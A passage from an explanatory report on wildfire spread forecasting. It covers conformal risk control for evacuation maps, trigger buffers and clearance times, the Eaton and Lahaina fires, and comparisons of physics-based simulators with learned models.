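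If its assumptions hold, the method guarantees that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat{t}\,)\big] \le \alpha,$$

which means that the expected miss rate on the next fire is no higher than the target. To see why, imagine that the next fire is already in the calibration set. A threshold that meets the target for all *n* + 1 fires has an average miss rate of at most α. If the next fire is equally likely to be any of them, its expected miss rate is also at most α. The real method does not know the next fire's miss rate, so it assumes the worst and picks a threshold that is the same or lower.

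The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration fires and the next fire would not change how likely the sequence is. Fires drawn at random from one pool meet this condition, but a fire from a new season may not.

The method does not need calibrated probabilities, which is an advantage over the cost rule. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, point out that it relies only on how the model ranks the cells, so a correction that keeps the ranking does not change the result. But the formula does not include false alarms, so a poor model can meet the target by flagging most of the map.

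Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where a missed pixel of polyp corresponds to a missed cell of fire. They set a target miss rate of 10%, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in some divisions.

### The method on wildfire maps

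*Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, March 2026) applies the method to Next Day Wildfire Spread with a 5% target. Dayan presents this as the first use of conformal risk control in wildfire spread prediction. Xu, Zuniga Vazquez and colleagues (2022) had already used a related technique in *Wildfire modeling with point process and conformal prediction* to measure the uncertainty of a model of wildfire activity.

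Dayan compared three models. The first, LightGBM, combines many decision trees and is "tabular", meaning that it treats each cell as a row in a table. The second is the small U-Net with the ROC area of 0.969 reported earlier. The third adds a graph network to a U-Net.

| Model | ROC area | Burning cells found at 0.5 | Share of map flagged after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.854 | 7% | 62.6% |
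| U-Net | 0.969 | 39% | 14.9% |
| U-Net with graph network | 0.964 | 72% | 15.1% |

After control, all three models found about 94% to 95% of the burning cells. Dayan concludes that the method provides the safety, while the model's quality determines how much land officials have to evacuate. The results support the second claim. The tabular model had to flag more than four times as much land as the U-Net to find the same share of fire, and the graph network added nothing useful.

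Even the U-Net's map includes many false alarms, and their number is hard to judge because the paper gives two different figures for the share of cells that burn. The text gives about 5%, but one table lists a constant equal to the share of cells without fire, with values of 0.987 and 0.988, which implies that only 1.2% to 1.3% burn. The lower figure is close to the 1% that Esparza and colleagues found in the same dataset.

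A flagged cell is less likely to contain fire when less of the map burns. If 5% of cells burned, about 32% of the cells the U-Net flagged would contain fire. If 1.25% burned, 8% would. On a map of 4,096 cells with the lower rate, the U-Net would flag about 610 cells to find 48 of the 51 burning, an area 12 times as large as the fire. The tabular model would flag about 2,560.

### The cost ratio behind a 5% target

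A target miss rate also implies a cost ratio, although nobody has to choose one. The U-Net's threshold under control was 0.0023, or roughly 0.002. Turning the cost rule around gives

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{0.998}{0.002} = 499.$$

If the U-Net's probabilities are calibrated, using this threshold means accepting nearly 500 false alarms to avoid one miss. The unrounded threshold gives 434.

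That is the number of false alarms per extra burning cell for the last cells added to the map. The average over all the added cells is much lower. At a threshold of 0.5, the U-Net flags about 29 of the 4,096 cells, and 20 of those are burning. Lowering the threshold to 0.0023 finds 28 more burning cells and adds about 550 false alarms, or 20 for each extra burning cell. An agency that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer 0.0023 to 0.5, but would do better still with a threshold of 0.01. That threshold would miss more than 5% of the fire but let many more people stay at home.

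Stricter targets sharply increase false alarms because some fire has almost no warning signs in the data. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) used a similar method to set alarm thresholds for two camera-based detectors. At a 5% target, the detectors raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke, and at a 1% target, on 6.7% to 21.9%. In some of the missed images, the detector had found nothing, so they would have been missed at any threshold above zero. On a spread map, a spot fire far downwind, like the one in D2, can have the same effect.

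### How far the guarantee holds

The guarantee applies to the average miss rate across fires. An average of 5% could mean that the maps miss 5% of every fire, or that they find 19 fires completely and miss the twentieth. In four example maps from Dayan's paper, the share of burning cells found after control was 98%, 83%, 100% and 100%. The second map missed 17% of its fire, more than three times the target. Luo and Zhou describe the same problem in medical images, where the miss rate is very high for some images and almost zero for others.

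The average is also over possible sets of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. But an agency calibrates its model once, on one set of past fires. If those fires happened to be easy to predict, its threshold will be too high for every fire until the agency recalibrates.

Dayan's calculation also differs from the five steps above in that it pools the cells from all 2,781 calibration maps and treats each cell as a separate sample. Neighbouring cells burn together, so they are not independent, and Dayan acknowledges that pooling them formally breaks the exchangeability assumption. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) also gives the dependence between neighbouring pixels as a reason why standard results do not apply. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2023) recommends counting each labelled image as one sample if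 the guarantee must hold in particular parts of the image.

Pooling also changes what the 5% refers to. Dayan concludes that the method will detect at least 95% of *fires*, but the calculation is over burning cells. As with pooled recall, a model can meet the target while missing small fires entirely.

The measured miss rates are about 5% to 6%, slightly above the 5% target in places. The guarantee limits the average miss rate, so an excess this small on some test sets does not disprove it. However, the results do not confirm the paper's claim that the miss rate is no more than 5%.

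The test was also easy. Dayan randomly assigned 70% of the dataset to training, 15% to calibration and 15% to testing. The calibration and test maps therefore come from the same years and may even show the same fires. An agency would apply the threshold to fires in a future season.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit for the case in which the next fire comes from a different distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat{t}\,)\big] \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}(Z_i, Z_{n+1}).$$

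TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. $Z_i$ is a calibration fire with its inputs and outcome, and $Z_{n+1}$ is the next fire. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration fires, and the distance between each one's distribution and the next fire's is 0.001. The distances add up to 1, which raises the limit for a 5% target to 105%. A map can miss at most 100% of a fire, so the formula provides no protection in this case.

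The calibration can also be corrected for a change in the mix of fires. If grass fires will be twice as common next season, each past grass fire counts twice as much. The correction assumes that fires with the same inputs still spread in the same way, so it would not help if a shortage of crews let fires spread faster in the same weather and fuel. The agency also has to know or estimate the new mix.

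Evidence from floods suggests how large the error can be. Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, set thresholds for satellite flood maps using all floods but one, then tested them on the one left out. With a target miss rate of 10%, the average was 17% in Somalia and 20% in Nigeria, although the Nigerian figure comes from only four groups of images. The labels include permanent water, so these miss rates are not for new flooding alone. Data from different named disasters are not even approximately exchangeable, whether the disasters are fires or floods.

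Recalibrating on the new event needs more data than is available in an emergency. When Nisfer and colleagues recalibrated with ten labelled groups from the new flood, they got a threshold that was above zero and also met the target less than 1% of the time. With twenty groups, from a different selection of floods, the figure was 8%. A threshold of zero flags the whole map, so it always meets the target but is useless.

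The added 1 in the formula explains part of this failure. With ten groups, a 10% target requires an average miss rate of no more than 1% on the calibration data. A wildfire yields one new labelled map a day, so an agency would need at least 19 days of maps to set a 5% target for that fire alone. Even with that many maps, the first days of a fire are not exchangeable with its third week.

### A map with no safe cells

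Dayan also proposes a version with three zones: SAFE, MONITOR and EVACUATE. It adds a margin on each side of the controlled threshold to allow for the share of burning cells rising or falling by 10%. Cells above the upper boundary are marked EVACUATE, cells below the lower one are marked SAFE, and a person reviews the MONITOR cells in between.

On the test maps, the SAFE zone was empty for all three models. The U-Net put 5.1% of cells in EVACUATE and 94.9% in MONITOR. The margin, which depends largely on the share of cells without fire (close to 1), was about 0.02. The base threshold was only about 0.003, so subtracting the margin put the lower boundary below zero, where no probability can fall.

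The paper reports 100% coverage for this version, but it counts a burning cell as covered if the cell is in either EVACUATE or MONITOR. With no SAFE zone, every cell is in one or the other, so a map that marked every cell MONITOR without using a model would also have 100% coverage. A family in the MONITOR zone depends on a reviewer checking their street in time, and on this map the reviewer has nearly 3,900 square kilometres to check.

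The three-zone version also weights a miss five times as heavily as a false alarm. If the probabilities were calibrated, this weighting would give a threshold of 16.7%, about 70 times the one the U-Net used under control. An agency could defend either threshold, but it should know which one its map uses.

### Repairs

Dayan suggests setting the two boundaries separately. The upper one would limit the share of burning cells left out of EVACUATE, and the lower one would limit the share of unburned cells left out of SAFE. This would probably give the map a SAFE zone, because there are plenty of unburned cells to calibrate on. But the lower limit only ensures that the SAFE zone is large, and a large zone can still contain burning cells. Residents need a limit on the share of burning cells that the map labels SAFE.

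Dayan also proposes calculating a miss rate for each map and calibrating on those rates, as in the five steps above. Dayan expects a drawback, because the number of samples falls from millions of cells to 2,781 maps. The direct effect would be tiny, since the average miss rate on the calibration maps would have to be 4.97% instead of 5%. The flagged area could still grow considerably, because small fires would count as much as large ones and models often miss small fires. Maps in which nothing burns the next day have no miss rate and would have to be left out. Several maps can also come from one fire, so the calibration would ideally use one result per fire. Dayan also describes tests on later seasons and other regions as critical before any agency uses the method.

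Setting a separate threshold for each type of fire can reduce differences in miss rates that an average hides. Sandireddy's detectors met a 5% target for misses overall because they did better on easier images, but they caught only about 91% to 92% of images with smoke and no flames, often the earliest sign of a fire. Luo and Zhou set a separate threshold for each group of images, which made miss rates more consistent on polyp images. A fire agency could do the same for windy days or for fires in their first three days, if it had enough past fires in each group.

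Luo and Zhou also replace the fixed threshold with one that adapts to each map. It flags the most likely cells until their probabilities add up to a set share of the map's total, and calibration determines that share. On the sixteen-cell map, the probabilities add up to 4.27, and the seven most likely cells hold just over 80% of that. On a young fire where every probability is low, this method would still flag the most likely cells, while a fixed threshold might flag nothing. The method needs calibrated probabilities because it relies on their total. It would still miss the spot fire in D2 unless the share were much higher.

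Changing how error is measured may help evacuation decisions more than changing the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can limit how often large misses occur, instead of limiting the average miss. An agency could require that the model miss more than 20% of the burning cells in no more than 10% of fires. With 99 calibration fires, the agency would choose the highest threshold at which no more than nine fires have misses that large.

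The method would also work if it counted residents instead of cells, because the share of threatened residents the map misses can only fall as the flagged area grows. But the calibration could then use only fires that reached populated areas, and there are far fewer of those fires.

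## From a risk map to an evacuation order

A threshold turns a probability map into a flagged area, but the people in that area need enough time to leave. An order that comes too late can put them on the road when the fire reaches it.

### The time an order needs

Clearance time runs from the order until everyone is out. Li, Cova and Dennison (2019), in *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models*, divide it into the time households take to receive the warning, prepare and drive away. Officials also need time to decide. If *A* is the time until the fire reaches the first homes or the road out, everyone gets away only if

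$$A > T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{warn}} + T_{\text{prepare}} + T_{\text{drive}}.$$

Suppose a fire is moving towards a village at 3 km/h, and the residents need three hours from the order to get out. The fire covers 9 km in that time, so officials must issue the order while the fire is at least 9 km away. If they take an hour to decide, they need to learn of the threat when the fire is at least 12 km away.

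The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of the fire's speed. If the wind picks up just after the order and doubles the fire's speed to 6 km/h, the fire covers the 9 km in 90 minutes, when residents still need another 90 minutes to get out.

Nine kilometres is nine cells on a 1 km map and 24 on a 375 m map. Next-day models become less accurate the farther they predict from today's fire.

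### What a daily map leaves out

A next-day map gives the chance that a cell will contain fire at some time in the next 24 hours, but not the hour. Suppose officials receive a map at midnight that gives each of two villages a 60% chance of fire, and each village needs three hours to evacuate. If the fire reaches the first village at 1 a.m., its residents have only one hour to leave. If it reaches the second at 4 p.m., that evacuation could start as late as 1 p.m.

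An official who has only this map could order both villages out at once. People in the second village would then leave 13 hours earlier than necessary, many of them for a fire that never came. Forecasts for shorter periods, such as FireGraphNet's 12 hours, narrow the range but still give no arrival time.

Officials can still use the daily map to prepare, for example by warning residents to pack, requesting buses for a care home or posting a lookout overnight. They can then base the evacuation order on where the fire actually is.

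### Triggers and trigger buffers

Emergency managers often choose a trigger for an evacuation order in advance. The trigger is usually a ridge, river or road, and when the fire crosses it, they order the people beyond it to leave. During Colorado's Waldo Canyon Fire in 2012, firefighters used a ridge line above the Mountain Shadows community as a trigger.

Gopakumar and Pannozzo draw on hazard-warning research in which a trigger links a predicted condition to an action for a particular group. For example, a care home might leave when the fire crosses a distant ridge, and everyone else when it crosses a nearer one. This research also counts a warning that is too weak as a false negative, so advising a village to pack when it needs to leave would count as one.

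A trigger buffer is the area around a community from which fire could reach it within a chosen time *T*. Li and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. A fire simulator estimates how fast fire would spread from each 30 m cell in eight directions, given the fuel, slope and wind.
2. Dividing distance by speed gives the fire's travel time between neighbouring cells.
3. Starting from the homes and working outwards, a program finds the fastest route that fire could take from each cell to the community.
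4. Every cell whose fastest route takes no longer than *T* belongs to the buffer.

In symbols,

$$\tau(c) = \min_{\text{routes from } c} \sum \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{fire speed}}, \qquad B_T = \{\,c : \tau(c) \le T\,\}.$$

If *T* is the clearance time, officials should give the order no later than the moment the fire enters the buffer.

The buffer extends farthest upwind. With a west wind, fire might approach the village at 3 km/h from the west but only 0.5 km/h from the north, so a three-hour buffer would reach 9 km to the west and 1.5 km to the north. A fire 2 km north of the village would be outside the buffer, but it could arrive in 40 minutes if the wind turned and blew from the north.

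Officials can guard against this by drawing buffers for several plausible winds and acting when the fire enters any of them. This makes the overall buffer larger and leads to more needless evacuations. NIST recommends that communities plan notification and evacuation before a fire, using local knowledge, and notes that both spread and evacuation models need more research.

### Adding the traffic

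In earlier trigger models, users chose *T* by judgement. Li and colleagues instead estimated it with a traffic simulation of Julian, a small town in the hills of San Diego County, California. Julian has three main exits, but they assumed that everyone would leave by the western one if a fire came from the southeast. They simulated 744 households, first with an average of two cars each and then with four, and ran each case 100 times. The table gives the slowest run.

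| Evacuees who have reached safety | Two cars per household | Four cars per household |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53 min | 75 min |
| 50% | 88 min | 151 min |
| 75% | 128 min | 229 min |
| 95% | 160 min | 292 min |

Because every car sets off within 80 minutes of the warning, drivers spend much of the remaining time queueing. Doubling the number of cars adds more than two hours to the time needed to evacuate 95% of people. If the fire were moving at 3 km/h, officials would then have to give the order when it was 14.6 km away instead of 8 km.

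Planning for the average evacuation time would be risky. With two cars per household, 95% of people got out in 149 minutes on average, but 42 of the 100 runs took longer.

Li and colleagues then combined the traffic with a simulated fire that started 4 km from the town. When they based the buffer on the time 25% of evacuees needed to get out, the nearest car was 128 m from the flames as the fire reached the town. With the 95% buffer, the nearest car still on the road was 9.7 km away in the two-car case and 6.8 km in the four-car case.

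This was an easy test of the buffers. The researchers used the same fire speeds to draw them and to simulate the fire, so the fire arrived almost exactly when predicted. The fire was also slow, taking nearly six hours to cover the 4 km. Everyone in the simulation was at home, received the warning at the same moment and obeyed it, and no smoke slowed the traffic. A real evacuation could take much longer.

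Household behaviour is hard to predict, too. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (Polock, Dutta and Das, 2026) used survey answers from 853 residents of California, Colorado and Oregon to predict who would leave early. The best model was right 62% of the time. The researchers think departure depends heavily on things a survey cannot capture, such as smoke, alerts and how close the fire is.

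### Feeding a probabilistic forecast into a trigger

Li and colleagues attach a probability to each buffer, but it reflects only the variation in traffic. Kalogeropoulos proposes treating the fire's arrival and the evacuation time as uncertain together. If $A_x$ is the time the fire needs to reach the community from position *x*, and *C* is the clearance time, officials could set the trigger where

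$$P(A_x < C) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the chance they will accept that people are still leaving when the fire arrives.

Suppose ten simulations start with the fire on a ridge. It reaches the village after 2, 3.5, 4, 4, 5.5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 hours, and in one run it never arrives. Clearance takes three hours if the road stays open (an 80% chance) and five if a crash blocks a lane (20%). The fire beats a three-hour evacuation in one run and a five-hour evacuation in four, so the overall risk is

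$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

An official who will accept only a 5% risk needs a trigger farther out than this ridge. The calculation also assumes that fire and traffic are independent. Strong wind can speed up the fire and blow trees onto the road at the same time, so the real risk is probably above 16%.

A next-day model cannot supply the arrival times, but it could help estimate whether the fire will cross the ridge tomorrow. That estimate depends on how strongly the cells tend to burn together, as well as on each cell's probability. For a ridge of five cells, each with a 10% chance of burning, the chance that at least one burns is 41% if the cells are independent, 10% if they always burn together, and 50% if no two ever burn on the same day. Neighbouring cells tend to burn together, but the map does not show how strongly.

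A model that produces many complete fire maps would avoid the problem, because an analyst could calculate the share of maps in which fire crosses the ridge.

### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire shows how the time for an evacuation order can run out. It started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the mountains above Altadena. Lake Avenue runs north to south through the town, and the first orders covered only the area east of it. The times below come from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) and from Los Angeles County's extract of McChrystal Group's review.

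| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, all east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:00 p.m. | Orders for two zones on the eastern side of Lake Avenue |
| 9:08–9:52 p.m. | Satellite maps record a large movement west across the mountain slopes, which commanders cannot see |
| 11:20 p.m. | The wind in Rubio Canyon, above Altadena, begins to turn and line up with the canyon |
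| 12:55 a.m. | First verified building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear by radio that the fire is moving west and start choosing zones |
| About 3:00 a.m. | They pass the zones to the county's emergency office |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go out for areas west of Lake Avenue |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Most of the 19 people who died lived in western Altadena, according to Pasadena Now.

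The account that firefighters suggested evacuating western Altadena before midnight now looks doubtful. Text messages sent just after the phone call in which they reportedly did so name only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, to the east, and already under evacuation orders. An amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) accepts that the messages do not confirm any discussion of Altadena. The messages do not rule it out either, since the call lasted six minutes and could have covered more than they mention.

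How much a forecast could have helped depends on whether anyone raised the danger before midnight. If someone did, the failure lay in command and alerting. If nobody did, commanders needed a better picture of the fire.

Citygate concludes that commanders were not to blame for the delay in ordering the evacuation, because they did not know the fire had moved west. The county hired Citygate at the fire department's request, which is a reason for caution, but the firm checked people's recollections against phone records, dispatch logs and satellite data.

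Its conclusion also depends partly on what counts as the fire's arrival. The order came more than an hour and a half before the main front crossed Lake Avenue, but two and a half hours after the first verified building fire on the western side. At 2:33 a.m., a police officer reported that a whole street there was on fire.

A spread model could have been useful that night during the several hours when the fire was moving through mountain vegetation. Citygate argues that it would not have helped, because such models work in vegetation but not among buildings, and analysts need regular observations to correct them. Both limits are real, but the satellite program FireGuard was mapping the fire every 15 to 45 minutes, though its maps did not reach the commanders. A next-day forecast would have added little, but a current map showing the fire moving west, together with the change in wind, might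 have prompted an earlier order.

The county now warns the zones next to an evacuation order, and that simple rule might have done more than either. If it had applied in January 2025, the 9 p.m. orders would have triggered warnings just across Lake Avenue more than six hours before the first order there. Zones farther west would still have had no warning.

Faster alerting would have helped as well. Commanders took about 42 minutes to choose the zones and pass them on, and the emergency office took another 25 to send the orders. A fire moving at 3 km/h covers more than 3 km in that time.

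A separate review for California's governor found that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for a wind-driven fire that spreads through a town (Becker, 2026, *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*). Poor communication also made evacuations and rescues harder, according to Firehouse's *Chaos, Missteps, Command Snafus at Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026).

### The Lahaina fire

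In Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the fire left even less time. On the morning of August 8, 2023, a fire broke out in dry grass on the edge of town. Firefighters declared it contained by about 9 a.m. and left in the early afternoon. Shortly before 3 p.m., residents reported flames in the same area, and investigators later concluded that the morning fire had rekindled. Strong winds drove it through the town to the sea, and 102 people died.

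Police and firefighters told people to leave, but the county did not send its evacuation alert to mobile phones until after 4 p.m. By then, many people had no signal. The county never sounded its outdoor sirens, and fallen power lines closed some of the roads out.

Officials had a National Weather Service forecast that warned of high winds and dangerous fire conditions. A next-day spread model could not have predicted the fire, because it needs an existing fire as input and none was burning in Lahaina on August 7.

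Even a perfect prediction at 3 p.m. would have left too little time for a full evacuation by car. Officials had a better opportunity earlier in the day, when they could have treated a contained fire in a windstorm as a continuing threat, kept crews there and told people nearby to be ready. After 3 p.m., lives depended mainly on how fast the warning travelled and whether the roads were open.

### What a needless evacuation costs

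An unnecessary evacuation can delay a necessary one. Some people outside an evacuation zone leave when they hear that their neighbours have been told to go, which researchers call an evacuation shadow. Li and colleagues did not simulate this, but their four-car case suggests that if people from outside added as many extra cars to the same road as that case did, the time to get 95% of evacuees out could rise from 160 minutes to nearly 300.

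In January 2025, millions of people outside the Los Angeles evacuation zones received messages telling them to leave, according to *Palisades Fire*, a timeline from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute. The timeline describes panic and confusion. The alert system caused the false alarm, so a better fire map would not have prevented it.

Evacuation itself can be dangerous for people in hospitals and care homes. David Dosa and colleagues studied more than 36,000 nursing-home residents in the path of four hurricanes on the US Gulf Coast. They estimated that evacuation raised the chance of dying within 90 days by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

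That figure changes the threshold a care home should use. Suppose evacuation adds 3 percentage points to a resident's risk of death, and a fire that catches the home unprepared would kill half the residents. Evacuation then saves lives only if the chance of such a fire is above 0.03/0.5, or 6%. At the 1% threshold that might suit a healthy family with a car, evacuation would be expected to kill more residents than it saved. Hurricane evacuations may involve longer journeys than wildfire evacuations, so the added risk in a wildfire could be lower.

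Care homes also need more time to evacuate, so waiting for certainty is dangerous. During the Eaton Fire, crews moved about 250 patients from a convalescent hospital in Pasadena while flames burned nearby. At a retirement community west of Lake Avenue, the evacuation began at about 4 a.m. and took several hours because crews had to bring residents with limited mobility down flights of stairs. An early warning would let staff arrange vehicles and medicines, then move residents only if the risk rose.

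The financial cost is easier to measure. The economist John Whitehead estimated that evacuating North Carolina's ocean counties for a hurricane would cost households about $1 million to $50 million in total, depending on the storm and how widely officials ordered people out. A fire zone is usually much smaller, but a fire can force people out several times in one season.

Findings differ on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a false alarm for the first had little effect on decisions about the second.

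This may be because tornado warnings are frequent and give people minutes to act, while people can follow a hurricane for days and see why officials expected it to hit. A wildfire warning may resemble either, depending on the fire. Neither study justifies withholding an order to protect the credibility of the next one, but explaining afterwards why the fire did not come is consistent with both.

False reassurance can also keep people at home. During the Eaton Fire, the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made some residents west of Lake Avenue less willing to leave, according to Los Angeles County. A forecast map that leaves a neighborhood blank could have the same effect on its residents.

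### The misses that matter most

The most dangerous misses can be in places where nobody lives. At around 9:30 p.m., the Eaton Fire moved west across empty mountain slopes, which put it above western Altadena hours before the evacuation order. A score weighted by residents would have given this movement no weight. Researchers could capture such misses by separately scoring new fire inside a community's trigger buffer, including cells with no homes. They could also measure how many hours in advance the forecast first showed that the fire might enter the buffer.

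Failing to predict fire on an exit road can matter more than failing to predict it in the town the road serves. If fire reaches the only road out of a village, nobody can drive away, and the clearance time becomes meaningless. Yet the cell containing the road may have no residents and count as only one false negative among dozens. Li and colleagues also found that cars queue where roads meet, so a fire near a junction could trap many people at once. The evacuation trigger for a village with one exit road should protect the road as well as the houses.

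Late warnings are especially dangerous for people who cannot drive away. In a survey, Polock and colleagues identified a group of households with little access to private vehicles, little or no evacuation planning and less access to smartphones or GPS. They recruited respondents online, so the survey probably under-represents this group.

Traffic models can leave out households without cars. Li and colleagues drew each household's number of cars at random from a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, which leaves about 13.5% of households, or roughly 100 of the 744 in Julian, without a car. Because the simulation moves only vehicles, its clearance time excludes those households. A plan based on the 160-minute figure would include no time for a bus to collect them.

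*Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance* (Fryer, Dennison and Cova, 2013) modelled buffers for fire crews escaping on foot, by engine or by bulldozer, and found that travel time mattered most to a buffer's size. By the same reasoning, residents who have to wait for a lift need a larger buffer.

Most of the 31 people who died in the Eaton and Palisades fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities, according to a state audit reported by MyNewsLA. The auditors recommended more targeted help for people who need assistance to evacuate. In Altadena, some older residents were not following the digital alerts, and the sheriff's department had too few vehicles to cover every neighbourhood. Residents who don't follow the alerts have only the time left to evacuate after someone comes to their door.

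## Simulators, emulators and human judgement in fire agencies

There is no public record of a fire agency basing evacuation orders on a machine-learning model of next-day spread. Agencies do use machine learning during fires, mainly to detect them, sort incoming data and plan where crews should work. Their analysts still rely mostly on physics-based simulators to forecast where a fire will go.

### What agencies run during a fire

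Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, says in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) that AI is now part of fire monitoring, detection, data transfer and the distribution of information across the United States. His examples do not include spread forecasting. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026), also published in September 2026, reported that researchers were testing AI forecasts of fire and smoke. Federal agencies were already using drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite planned burns.

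Three of the US Forest Service's six models used machine learning in 2023, according to Howard. One of them, Potential Control Locations, estimates where crews have the best chance of stopping a fire. During a 2022 fire in Colorado, it estimated better chances on the western side of the operating area, and responders used that result to plan their work. Researchers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that most machine learning in wildfire modelling improves the inputs, such as vegetation maps, so a physics-based forecast may already depend on data produced by machine learning.

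In Alberta, duty officers use a learned model to predict where new fires are likely to start. Microsoft, whose cloud software runs the model, says it can help them decide whether to hire expensive helicopters. A wrong prediction can leave a district short of crews, but it doesn't cause anyone to evacuate.

*As wildfires intensify, UB researchers test if AI can improve fire spread* (Page, 2026) notes that US agencies have used the FARSITE simulator for fires already burning since the mid-1990s. Canada has Prometheus and FireSTARR. The Forest Service's FSPro simulates a live fire many times, with different weather each time, then maps the share of runs in which each cell burns. Fire analysts are therefore used to probability maps, and a learned model would give them a new way to calculate one.

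### How FARSITE grows a fire

FARSITE calculates how fast fire moves at each point on its edge with an equation that Richard Rothermel published in 1972:

$$R = \frac{I_R\,\xi\,(1+\phi_w+\phi_s)}{\rho_b\,\varepsilon\,Q_{ig}}.$$

The numerator is the heat that reaches unburned fuel. $I_R$ is the rate at which the fire releases heat, and ξ is the share that reaches the fuel ahead on flat ground with no wind. The factors $\phi_w$ and $\phi_s$ add the effects of wind and slope. The denominator is the heat needed to ignite that fuel. It depends on how densely the fuel is packed ($\rho_b$), how much of it has to heat up (ε) and how much heat each kilogram needs ($Q_{ig}$). $Q_{ig}$ rises with moisture.

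To turn these speeds into a map, the program repeats four steps:

1. At many points along the fire's edge, it looks up the fuel, slope, moisture and wind.
2. It calculates the speed at each point and draws a small ellipse around it, longest in the direction in which wind and slope push the fire. The ellipse marks how far fire from that point could travel in the next time step.
3. It joins the outer edges of all the ellipses to make the new perimeter.
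4. It moves on to the next time step, with new weather if there is any.

The method of growing a fire front from many small ellipses comes from Christiaan Huygens's theory of light waves. The program simulates the fire's spread over time, so it gives the time at which the fire reaches each cell.

An error in the wind changes that arrival time. Suppose a fire would move at 0.2 km/h on flat ground in still air, the wind factor is 9 and the slope factor is 2. The fire moves at 0.2 × (1 + 9 + 2), or 2.4 km/h, and reaches a village 4.8 km away in two hours. If the forecast wind is too weak and the wind factor comes out as 5, the simulated fire takes three hours. An official who needs two and a half hours to clear the village would expect to have half an hour to spare, but the fire would arrive half an hour before the evacuation was finished.

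Fuel maps are another source of error. They sort vegetation into a few types, and Page notes that they take a lot of labour to produce and can be badly out of date. A hillside that burned two summers ago may still be mapped as forest.

Some errors come from what the simulator leaves out. A large fire heats the air and changes the wind around it, but FARSITE does not adjust its wind input to reflect this. It also treats built-up land as unburnable. WRF-SFIRE, a more elaborate simulator, calculates the fire and the atmosphere together, which takes much more computing power. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching*, Shaddy, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that even the most sophisticated models drift significantly from the real fire within one to two days. They attribute this to incomplete physics, uncertain inputs and the chaotic growth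 of small differences.

### The Buffalo comparison

In *Assessment of deep learning models integrated with weather and environmental variables*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) at the University at Buffalo tested machine-learning models against FARSITE on the same fires. They collected data on 221 fires that VIIRS detected in Hawaii between 2012 and August 2023. They trained five networks on 70% of these fires and tested them on 20%, forecasting 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours ahead.

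| Network | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53% | 46% | 0.494 |
| U-Net | 31% | 69% | 0.428 |
| U-Net with attention | 31% | 75% | 0.435 |
| ConvLSTM | 56% | 63% | 0.594 |
| ConvLSTM with attention | 54% | 65% | 0.591 |

The LSTM converts each map into a long list of numbers, which discards information about which cells are neighbours. The two U-Nets mostly predicted that fires would keep expanding, so they missed less fire but raised many more false alarms. The U-Net with attention finds about 11 more of every 100 burning cells than the ConvLSTM, with roughly ten more false alarms for each extra cell found. Kim and colleagues recommend the ConvLSTMs, but an agency that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the U-Net with attention.

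They then compared the two ConvLSTMs with FARSITE on the four Maui fires of August 2023, which they had kept out of training. All three models received the same fuel, terrain and weather data. FARSITE had higher precision and F1 than the ConvLSTMs, but lower recall.

FARSITE's lead over the learned models depends on the Lahaina fire, which destroyed a town. Twelve hours after the first satellite detections, far fewer cells were still burning, but the learned models wrongly predicted that the fire would stay about where it had been. FARSITE appeared to predict the decline only because it cannot simulate fire on urban land.

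| F1 without the Lahaina fire | 12 hours ahead | All later steps from the first map |
|---|---|---|
| ConvLSTM | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| ConvLSTM with attention | 0.484 | 0.472 |
| FARSITE | 0.488 | 0.474 |

Page's account of the study, published by the university in March 2026, reports FARSITE's higher F1 but does not mention Lahaina. Page concludes that AI can complement physics-based tools but not yet fully replace them. That is a sensible position for an agency, but these scores support it only weakly, because three fires are too few to show which kind of model is more accurate.

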